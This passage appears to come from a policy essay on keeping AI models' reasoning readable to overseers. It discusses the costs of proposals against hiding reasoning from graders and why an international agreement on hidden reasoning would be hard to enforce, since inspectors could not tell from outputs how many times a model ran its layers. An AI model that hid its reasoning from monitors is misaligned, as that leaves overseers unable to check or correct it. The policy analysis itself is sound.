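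This argument is much stronger for some proposals than for others. Hiding reasoning from graders takes little work, and Anwar and colleagues improved monitorability with almost no loss of accuracy. Developers give up more by running smaller models for longer, and would give up still more by forgoing better pretraining. Unreadable models also have drawbacks for developers, who may have to delay a release while they look for other evidence that the model is safe.

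Common rules would reduce the advantage of ignoring the expensive limits. In *US and China should wake up about working together on AI regulation*, Galetti (2026) calls for the two governments to cooperate. He argues that companies have a financial reason not to see reasoning they might have to disclose, though he admits he is speculating about their motives. An agreement on hidden reasoning would be hard to enforce because nobody can reliably tell from a model's answers how many times it ran its layers. Inspectors would need access to the model's design or the computers running it, which companies and governments have strong reasons to keep secret.
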